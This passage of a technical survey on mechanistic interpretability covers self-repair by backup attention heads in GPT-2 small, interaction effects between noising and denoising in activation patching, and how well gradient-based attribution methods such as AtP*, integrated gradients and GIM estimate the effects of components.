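Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are known backups. This is partly because E squares the effects, which favors heads that were already important. A head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.08, while one whose effect grows from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.21. Using the ratio instead of the difference avoids this and places all eight backups in the top 20, but Gong and colleagues prefer the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

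To test whether any equally severe damage would bring out the same heads, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of margin and size of the change to the logits. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. The S-inhibition heads gave 0.69 and the induction heads 0.36, even though both belong to the circuit, while a single name mover gave 0.94. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

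Normalization does not explain the result either. When its scale was fixed at the values from the intact model, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth, the average growth of the other heads became negative, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Replacing heads with averages instead of zeros gave an AUC of 0.974, and replacing them with activations from other prompts gave 0.961.

The labels are biased towards a method of this type, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone, looking for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The list has five heads, three of them known backups, and the growth score recovered the list with an AUC of 0.983.

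Tests of what the top eight heads do are less convincing. Ablating them together with the name movers should reproduce the effect of ablating the known backups with the name movers. The margins differed by 0.99 on average, which is large next to a joint effect of 1.30 and not much better than the 1.24 for random heads. Freezing the top eight after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, more than freezing the known backups did. But freezing the top eight heads by the gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, and none of those heads is a known backup. This again suggests that much of the repair takes place outside the known backups.

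### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure repair directly. They removed a primary set of heads, froze one other head at its intact output, and recorded the additional loss. The primary sets were the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, each tested on three kinds of prompt. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with a higher growth score tended to contribute more to the repair.

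The agreement is weak, however. The mean rank correlation is 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20, so the ranking by growth accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the ranking by repair. The correlation is about 0.20 for the name movers, 0.19 for the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. Noise may explain some of the weak agreement, because most heads probably repair almost nothing, so their order is arbitrary. Freezing a single head also underestimates its contribution to the repair if other heads can make up for it. Even so, the score is better for shortlisting heads than for predicting how much a given head compensates.

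The last test covered eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model had to continue a random sequence of tokens on its second appearance. Gong and colleagues ablated the model's four strongest induction heads, which were the primary set, together with the ten heads that had the highest growth scores. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the primary set with ten random heads.

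Random heads are easy to beat, though, since most heads have little to do with the task. In three of the eight models, ablating ten heads chosen by their single effects in the intact model did more damage than ablating ten chosen by the growth score, and choosing them by the gradient-based score did slightly more damage on average. The added heads may therefore have already been important in the intact model, rather than dormant backups. The test also did not compare joint effects with sums of single effects, so it does not show whether additivity fails in these models as it does among the eleven heads of GPT-2 small.

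## Interaction effects in activation patching

Ablating a backup head reduces performance more when the name movers have already been ablated. Similarly, even when a researcher patches only one component, the result depends on which prompt the rest of the network is run on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this dependence with four runs of the model.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching takes two prompts. On the clean prompt the model performs the task. The corrupted prompt changes the detail under study. For IOI, it may use three unrelated names so that no name repeats. A researcher can patch in either direction:

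- Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. The effect is the fall in the output, which is the component's single effect under counterfactual ablation.
- Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and gives one component its activation from the clean prompt. The effect is the rise in the output, or how much of the answer the component restores on its own.

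Y₁₀ is the output when the rest of the network has the clean prompt and the component has its corrupted activation. The first subscript refers to the rest of the network and the second to the component, with 1 meaning clean and 0 meaning corrupted.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network clean | Y₁₁ | Y₁₀ |
| Rest of the network corrupted | Y₀₁ | Y₀₀ |

The noising effect is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ and the denoising effect is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the second the pure indirect effect (PIE). The names come from causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Definitions vary between papers. For example, Judea Pearl's 2001 NIE corresponds to the PIE here.

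The difference between the two effects is the interaction

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀,

so NIE = PIE + INT. The equation is only a rearrangement of four numbers. To interpret it, one has to know what "the rest of the network" covers. For an attention head, it is the residual stream that enters the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass, because it carries information around the head. The head's output and the bypass add up to the stream that all later components read, and those components recompute their outputs in each of the four runs.

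Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream runs past it. Denoising a head keeps its bypass at the corrupted value, so any change in the output must have started at the head. Noising the head leaves the bypass clean, so the effect also depends on how later components combine the head's output with the rest of the stream.

INT can be positive or negative, as the two toy functions show. Let x₂ be the component and x₃ its bypass. For y = 2·x₂·x₃, noising x₂ has an effect of 2 and denoising it has an effect of 0, so INT is +2. For y = 2·max(x₂, x₃), noising has an effect of 0 and denoising has an effect of 2, so INT is −2.

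### Head 9.9 and other heads of the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every head of GPT-2 small on their 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the corrupted prompts have no repeated name. Mean ablation would not have worked, because the measurements require a corrupted run to start from and no prompt produces the average activation.

| Head | Class | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
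|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Putting the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing the same output from a clean run (noising) lowers it by 0.294, about a ninth as much, so the two effects differ by 2.281. For head 9.6, the effect changes sign. The head ranks second among the 144 heads under denoising but 142nd under noising, because the model does slightly better on average without it.

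The induction and duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. Their outputs encode that a name has occurred twice, which is useless in a corrupted prompt where no name repeats. Their denoising effects are therefore close to zero, so almost all of their noising effect is interaction.

Each ranking therefore misses a different group of heads. The published circuit has 26 heads. The top 26 by noising include all nine of its duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of those nine, head 5.5. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

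A negative interaction does not show why a head is redundant. Backup heads could explain part of the −2.281 interaction for head 9.9, but so could the negative name movers. These heads can't suppress the right name when the corrupted prompt does not contain it, so they would counteract head 9.9's clean output less in the corrupted run than in the clean run.

The denoising effect also varies widely between prompt pairs, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

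### The interaction as curvature

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and z′ the corrupted stream just after the component. The function Ψ maps this stream to the final output, so it contains all the later layers. The four runs evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram: z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B. Any point inside it has the form z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B, with s and t between 0 and 1. Let g(s, t) be the value of Ψ there. Then

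PIE = g(1, 0) − g(0, 0) and NIE = g(1, 1) − g(0, 1).

Both are the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, with the bypass corrupted in the first case and clean in the second. If Ψ is smooth, each equals the integral of the slope ∂g/∂s. Their difference is the integral of how much that slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1:

INT = ∫∫ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

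|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max‖H‖,

where the last factor is the strongest curvature of Ψ in any direction on the parallelogram. The interaction can only be large if the component changes, the bypass changes and the later layers bend in between.

The derivation requires Ψ to be smooth. This holds for GPT-2 because its activation function, softmax and normalization are all smooth. A ReLU has a kink, so the integral may not exist for networks that use it, but the definition of INT from four runs still applies.

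The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is separable on the parallelogram, meaning that g(s, t) is a function of s plus a function of t. Affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) are always separable, and curved maps can be too. For Ψ(u, v) = u² + v², a component that changes only u has no interaction with a bypass that changes only v. If u and v each change by 1, the bound is 2 although the interaction is 0.

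Vaidyanathan and colleagues report no Hessian values for a trained model, so the bound explains when interactions should be small but does not predict their size. To test how the interaction depends on δ_M, they gradually moved the patched activation from its clean to its corrupted value for six heads with different roles. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

### Close and distant prompts

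The bound has one factor for the change in the component and another for the change in the bypass. Both factors shrink as the two prompts get closer, so the interaction falls faster than the effects. For example, if Ψ(u, v) = 2uv and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 1 − ε on the corrupted one, the noising effect of u is 2ε and the interaction is 2ε². The interaction is then a fraction ε of the noising effect, which is all of it at ε = 1 and a tenth at ε = 0.1.

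Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by computing the rank correlation between average noising effect and average denoising effect across all heads.

| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
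| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | All names, with no repetition | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names, with no repetition | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and the corrupted prompt has 01 in place of 32. A gender-bias dataset falls in the middle, at 0.603. Vig and colleagues had earlier found the two effects about equal on sentences that differ in a single pronoun, and assumed there was no interaction. The curvature result suggests that this was mainly due to the prompts.

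The low correlations in the larger models probably overstate the disagreement. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so their order is close to arbitrary in both rankings, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads compared with 144 in the small model. But the rankings also disagree about heads that matter, as the results for head 9.9 and the induction heads show.

Choosing similar prompts reduces the part of the computation that patching can detect, but it doesn't make the network itself more additive. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly on both prompts. All four induction heads would then rank outside the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repetition.

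### Why compiled models look additive

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose correct circuit they know in advance. The Tracr compiler produces such models by translating a short program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

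Tracr gives every variable of the program a separate set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and an operation takes in only those variables that its line of the program mentions. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts.

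In trained models, unlike compiled ones, many heads read and write overlapping directions, and normalization makes every contribution depend on the size of the whole residual stream. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on compiled models and still miss head 9.9 in GPT-2.

### Patching several components at once

When a researcher patches a set of components in a clean run, the joint effect is

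Σ PIE + Σ INT + Σ xINT.

The first two sums run over the components and together give their single noising effects. The last runs over every group of two or more components in the set, and xINT is the interaction I(T) from the Möbius expansion. For two components A and B,

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅),

where the brackets list what the researcher has patched.

Despite the similar names, INT and xINT have opposite signs for the same pair. Putting the bypass in the place of B turns INT into Y(∅) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(A, B), the exact negative of xINT. For y = 2·x₂·x₃, INT is +2 and xINT is −2. The signs differ because INT is added to an effect measured in the corrupted run, while xINT is added to effects measured in the clean run. For components that raise the output, the signs mean the following:

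| | INT | xINT |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependence | Positive | Negative |
| Redundancy | Negative | Positive |

The published figures allow a direct test of additivity on the IOI circuit. The effects of noising each of its 26 heads alone add up to 5.66, but patching all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. In the expansion, this 4.75 is the sum of 3.51 from the pure effects, 2.15 from interactions with the bypass and −0.91 from interactions among the heads.

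The sum overshoots by only 19%, partly because much larger interaction terms largely cancel. The 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head all have negative interactions, which total −3.49. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover all have positive interactions, which total +2.62. Together, these 44 of the circuit's 325 pairs contribute −0.87.

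The interactions between the circuit and the other 118 heads do not cancel in this way. Patching all 144 heads causes a smaller loss than patching the circuit alone (3.68 against 4.75), because the two groups have an interaction of −2.52. This pattern holds for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not due to a few unusual prompts. The interaction also affects a common test of faithfulness, which patches everything outside the circuit and records the loss. The loss here is 1.44, but that result applies only while the circuit is intact.

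Even when noising and denoising agree for each component, the individual effects may not add up to the joint effect. Suppose that in a linear network, component A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0.9 on the corrupted one, component B outputs twice what A writes, and the final output is A + B. Noising and denoising both give an effect of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so INT is zero for each. The sum predicts that patching both will lower the output by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.3, from 3 to 2.7. Bringing the prompts closer shrinks these effects in proportion, so the sum still overshoots by two thirds. So neither the correlation of 0.996 nor the result for the Tracr programs shows that the effects of components in sequence would add.

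Real components can be both serial and redundant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the pair interactions among MLPs 0 to 3 of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Four of the six were negative, but MLP 2 had positive interactions with MLP 1 and MLP 3. These early MLPs were thought to form mostly a chain, in which each MLP relies on the ones before it, and that would make every interaction zero or negative. With mean ablation over the corrupted prompts, ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107, so their interaction is +0.216. Using each pair's own corrupted prompt instead gave +0.194 and didn't change the sign of any of the six interactions.

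### Backups that barely respond

The co-ablation experiments found that the eight backup heads matter more once the three name movers are gone. If so, each backup should have a clearly positive xINT with the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for the logit difference:

| Backup | Behaves like a name mover | Effect with name movers intact | Change after patching the name movers (xINT) |
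|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, hardly respond to the patch. INT would not have shown this, because all three have a negative INT, which suggests redundancy, though evidently not with the name movers. Head 11.2 responds most strongly, favouring the wrong name in the intact model and the right one after the patch.

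Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with other names. A zeroed name mover writes nothing, while a patched one probably still writes a name, but the wrong one. If some backups respond to the absence of a name, they would react to zeroing but not to patching. This is a guess that neither study tests.

Gong and colleagues also found the backups when they ablated with averages and random activations instead of zeros, but they took these values from the same IOI prompts, all of which contain a repeated name. They did not try matched prompts without a repeated name, so their check doesn't rule out the ablation value as the cause of the backups.

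Other differences explain at least part of the discrepancy. Head 9.0 does not receive the name movers' output, so it cannot respond to their ablation, whatever value replaces that output. The studies also use different measures. Gong and colleagues score changes in all logits in their search, and report that less than 1% of any backup's effect, measured by squared size, lies along the difference between the right and the wrong name. A backup can therefore rise in their ranking while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

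Gong and colleagues also measured the effect on the logit difference, but reported only an average over the eight backups, which rose by about 0.06. The average rise in the table above is 0.13, and head 11.2 accounts for more than half of it. The studies agree that the backups as a group matter more after the name movers are removed, but an average can hide three heads that do not respond. Isolating the role of the ablation value would require repeating the co-ablation with activations from matched prompts and recording the logit difference for each head.

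### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Comparing noising with denoising can also help classify the connections in a circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a component C that takes inputs from A and B through either an AND gate, where C is active only if both are, or an OR gate, where C is active if at least one is. Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate, because losing either one switches C off. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one input is not enough. For the OR gate, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither.

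In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, to the AND and OR gates. They built each gate from two attention heads and a ReLU. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the ADDER gate computes ReLU(x). They use zero as the corrupted value.

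| Gate | Noising effects | Denoising effects | Joint effect | Interaction of the pair (xINT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An AND gate is an example of serial dependence, and an OR gate is an example of redundancy. Only the ADDER gate satisfies the additive model.

Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of a real model by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. For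 OR gates, removing one connection did little.

The labels also fit the known roles of the heads. AND gates mostly combine inputs with different functions, as when an induction head requires input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly combine inputs with the same function, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head.

The share of additive connections depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues used three:

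- ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and drops every connection whose patching changes the result by less than a threshold. It gives nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections.
- EdgePruning learns a mask over all connections at once and gives mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues explain that an AND gate's effect is spread over several connections, so each one looks less valuable.
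- EAP, which relies on gradient estimates, finds noticeably few OR connections.

The similar numbers of AND and OR connections under ACDC follow partly from the procedure. Chen and colleagues make the noising and denoising circuits about equal in size, because otherwise many ADDER connections would appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled. But two circuits of equal size must have as many connections found only by noising as found only by denoising. The similar counts are therefore weak evidence about GPT-2, and the additive share is more informative.

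Counting connections also weights them all equally. When Chen and colleagues replaced whole gates, ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output by a clear margin, so the additive part of the circuit matters more than its one-third share suggests.

An ADDER label only requires that the noising and denoising effects are both large enough to pass the search. The two effects can still be very different, so the label does not establish additivity. If the same rule were applied to heads with a threshold of 0.2, head 9.9 would count as an ADDER, although its effect is 2.575 in one direction and 0.294 in the other.

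The labels can also misdescribe how components relate. The negative name movers, such as head 10.7, depend on the S-inhibition heads, such as head 8.6. Without head 8.6, the harm done by head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62. This is serial dependence, but xINT is positive, as it is for an OR gate, because the dependent component lowers the output.

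## Gradient estimates of component effects

Activation patching needs one run of the model for each component it measures. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for each activation, which is how much the output would change per unit change in that activation.

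### From a Taylor expansion to a sum

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a + δ its activation on the corrupted one. Write f for the output as a function of this activation, with everything downstream recomputed. If f is smooth, its Taylor expansion around a is

f(a + δ) = f(a) + δᵀ∇f + ½·δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where ∇f is the gradient at a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, so its estimate of the single effect f(a) − f(a + δ) is −δᵀ∇f, the gradient times the change. The estimate for a set of components is the sum of the estimates for its members. Additivity therefore holds by construction, whatever the network does.

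*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example in which the second-order term is as large as the effect itself. An attention head multiplies a query Q by a key K, both computed from the same input X. With X = 3, Q = 4X = 12 and K = 5X = 15, the product is 180, and setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, so the estimated drop is 3·120 = 360. Since the product equals 20X², its second derivative is 40, and the second-order term, which the estimate omits, is ½·40·3² = 180, equal to the error. The estimate is much better for a smaller change. Lowering X from 3 to 2.7 reduces the product by 34.2, and the gradient estimate is 36.

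*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error the same way, into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. A single Hessian-vector product gives the quadratic term and takes far less compute than calculating all of H. The paper uses this term to flag unreliable estimates and correct them.

### Two kinds of error

A sum of gradient scores can be wrong because it misjudges the single effects or because it leaves out interactions. For two components A and B that don't feed into each other, such as two heads in the same layer, the joint effect up to second order is

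−δ_Aᵀ∇_A f − δ_Bᵀ∇_B f − ½·δ_AᵀH_AA δ_A − ½·δ_BᵀH_BB δ_B − δ_AᵀH_AB δ_B.

Attribution patching keeps only the first two terms. The next two correct the estimated effects of ablating each component alone. The last term is the interaction between the components, and it depends on the same kind of mixed curvature as the interaction between a head and its bypass.

The choice of components determines whether the gradient misjudges a single effect or the sum misses an interaction. In the query-key example, the gradient misjudges the effect of X. If Q and K are the components instead, setting either to zero lowers the product by 180, and the gradient estimates each effect exactly. Setting both to zero also lowers the product by 180, but the sum predicts 360 because it leaves out the interaction between Q and K.

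When one component feeds another, the sum of their scores can mispredict the effect of patching both, even if all second derivatives are zero. In the linear network from the previous section, where B doubles what A writes, the gradient gives the exact effect of patching either component alone. The sum of these effects is still larger than the effect of patching both, because A's score includes its influence through B, which patching B overrides.

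Better estimates of single effects don't guarantee better predictions of joint effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of exact patches to learn the pattern of errors in gradient estimates and reuses it for other components or prompts. The paper warns that accurate single effects do not imply that a circuit is faithful when many components are patched together. In the ResNet-50, the error in estimating single effects and the error from adding them were both large. Measured single effects predicted ablations better than gradient estimates did, and COAR's fitted scores did better still.

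### A saturated softmax

Attention is especially prone to misjudged single effects. A head turns its attention scores into weights with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and their sum 1. With only two positions, the weight on the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the first score minus the second. Suppose the first position carries the answer, so that the head adds 5p to the correct logit. On the clean prompt d = 8 and p = 0.9997. Patching in the key from the corrupted prompt lowers d to −2 and p to 0.119, so the logit falls by 4.40.

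The slope of p at d = 8 is p(1 − p) = 0.00034. Multiplying this by the change of 10 and by 5 logits gives an estimated effect of 0.017, about 260 times too small. The softmax is saturated at this point, so small changes in the score have almost no effect. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.10, because the curvature at d = 8 is also close to zero and a correction based on local derivatives misses the steep region farther away.

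The estimate also depends on which prompt supplies the gradient. At d = −2 the slope is 0.105, which gives an estimate of 5.25 logits, 19% too high. Estimating the effect of denoising would therefore have revealed this key, but estimating the effect of noising would not.

### The corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues studied how often attribution patching misses important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored either every MLP neuron or the query, key, value and output of every head, separately at each token position. The tasks included IOI and naming the country of a city. They ranked components by their gradient scores and then measured the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact measurements reveal which scores are too high, so the serious errors are scores that are far too low.

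Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such scores, and their version of the method, AtP\*, adds a correction for each. The first cause is saturated attention. When patching a query or key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example above, multiplying the true change in p by 5 gives the correct 4.40. Recomputing the attention weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

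The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When GradDrop blocks a layer that carries much of the indirect effect, the two effects no longer cancel.

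The three largest misses that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B neurons fit this explanation fairly well. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because these cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt pair.

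Neither correction guarantees that every important component is found. To bound the size of any missed effect, Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of components, including each component with probability p. For each component, they subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. This difference estimates the same average effect as a least-squares fit. If components interact only in pairs, that effect is sᵢ + p·Σ Iᵢⱼ. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among components outside the top 1,024.

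This limit depends on effects being approximately additive. If p is 0.1, a component with a single effect of 0.5 and interactions totalling −5 has an average effect of zero, so the test could miss it no matter how many sets one draws. Serial dependence can cause this cancellation, while redundancy raises the average effect and makes the test more conservative.

Gradient rankings found the most important components with less compute than any of the alternatives tested, several of which relied on the effects of random or fixed groups being additive. Kramár and colleagues compared rankings but did not report how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the measured ones. Their results support using gradients to find components worth patching, but do not show that the scores add up to the correct total.

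### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by computing the gradient at several points between the two activations. For a smooth function,

f(a) − f(a + δ) = −δᵀ∫∇f(a + tδ) dt, with t from 0 to 1,

so the average slope along the path gives the exact effect. In the softmax example, the slopes at d = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.089. Multiplied by 10 and by 5, this gives 4.46 logits, close to the true 4.40. Each extra point on the path requires another forward and backward pass.

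What the average repairs depends on what moves along the path. If only one component's activation moves, the score approaches that component's single effect, and the sum still omits all interactions. Consider

y = 2(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃),

a smooth version of the redundant pair that equals 2·max(x₂, x₃) for on/off values. Moving x₂ from 1 to 0 while x₃ stays at 1 gives a slope of zero throughout. The score is zero, which is the correct single effect but says nothing about the joint effect of 2.

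If both components move together, each has a slope of 2(1 − t) at x₂ = x₃ = t, which averages 1. Moving both at once splits the interaction between the components, so their scores add up to the joint effect of 2. The scores give the right total only for ablating the whole set. For ablating either component alone, they predict an effect of 1, but the actual effect is 0.

### Self-repair inside the softmax

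Redundancy can also arise inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions, which hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the lost weight to the other position with the same value. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The single effects are zero and the interaction is +1, as in the redundant pair.

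Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and let gⱼ be the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ·Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other positions k.

In this head, the first two positions have equal slopes, so their difference is zero, and the third position has no weight. Saturation also makes this expression small, but it does so because one position has nearly all the weight. The two cases call for different remedies, because the gradient misses a large single effect when the softmax is saturated but is correct under self-repair, where the single effect is near zero. Under self-repair, only ablating the two scores jointly shows that they matter.

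Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They selected influential attention weights where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases from Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking task, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds and cover only cases where the theory predicts self-repair, so they don't show what share of all attention is redundant.

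Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. With attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weight on the third position rises from 0.3% to 4%, so the difference between its value and the others has more influence on the gradient.
- It treats the scale factor of each normalization as a constant, so the gradient ignores the amplification of other components after an ablation.
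- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. In the query-key example, this turns the estimate of 360 into the correct 180.

The method takes about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. Edin and colleagues tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using scores for the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, patches all the others from a counterfactual prompt, and measures the fraction of the model's logit difference that remains. A method's result is the area under the curve of this fraction as the share of connections kept goes from 0 to 1. The result can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out connections favouring the wrong answer can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

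| Score for each connection | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, path between activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, path between inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
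| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – |

On IOI in Qwen, attribution patching does no better than random scores. In GPT-2 small, replacing the gradient estimates with the exact effects of single components nearly doubles the result, so errors in estimating those effects were the main problem. On the multiple-choice task, the exact effects do no better than the gradient estimates, while GIM reaches 2.47. Interactions between components are a plausible reason, though this test has only 50 questions.

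The benchmark's second measure ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores. On that measure, GIM only matches integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which would explain its advantage on the first measure even if it estimates joint effects no better.

The softmax correction may also contribute less than its central place in the theory suggests. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time in a test that scored input tokens instead of connections. For BoolQ questions in Gemma-2-2B, they measured how much the output dropped as they replaced the highest-scoring tokens. The result fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the halving and to 0.37 without the fixed normalization, but only to 0.53 without the softmax correction. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the softmax correction left the result unchanged at 0.72.

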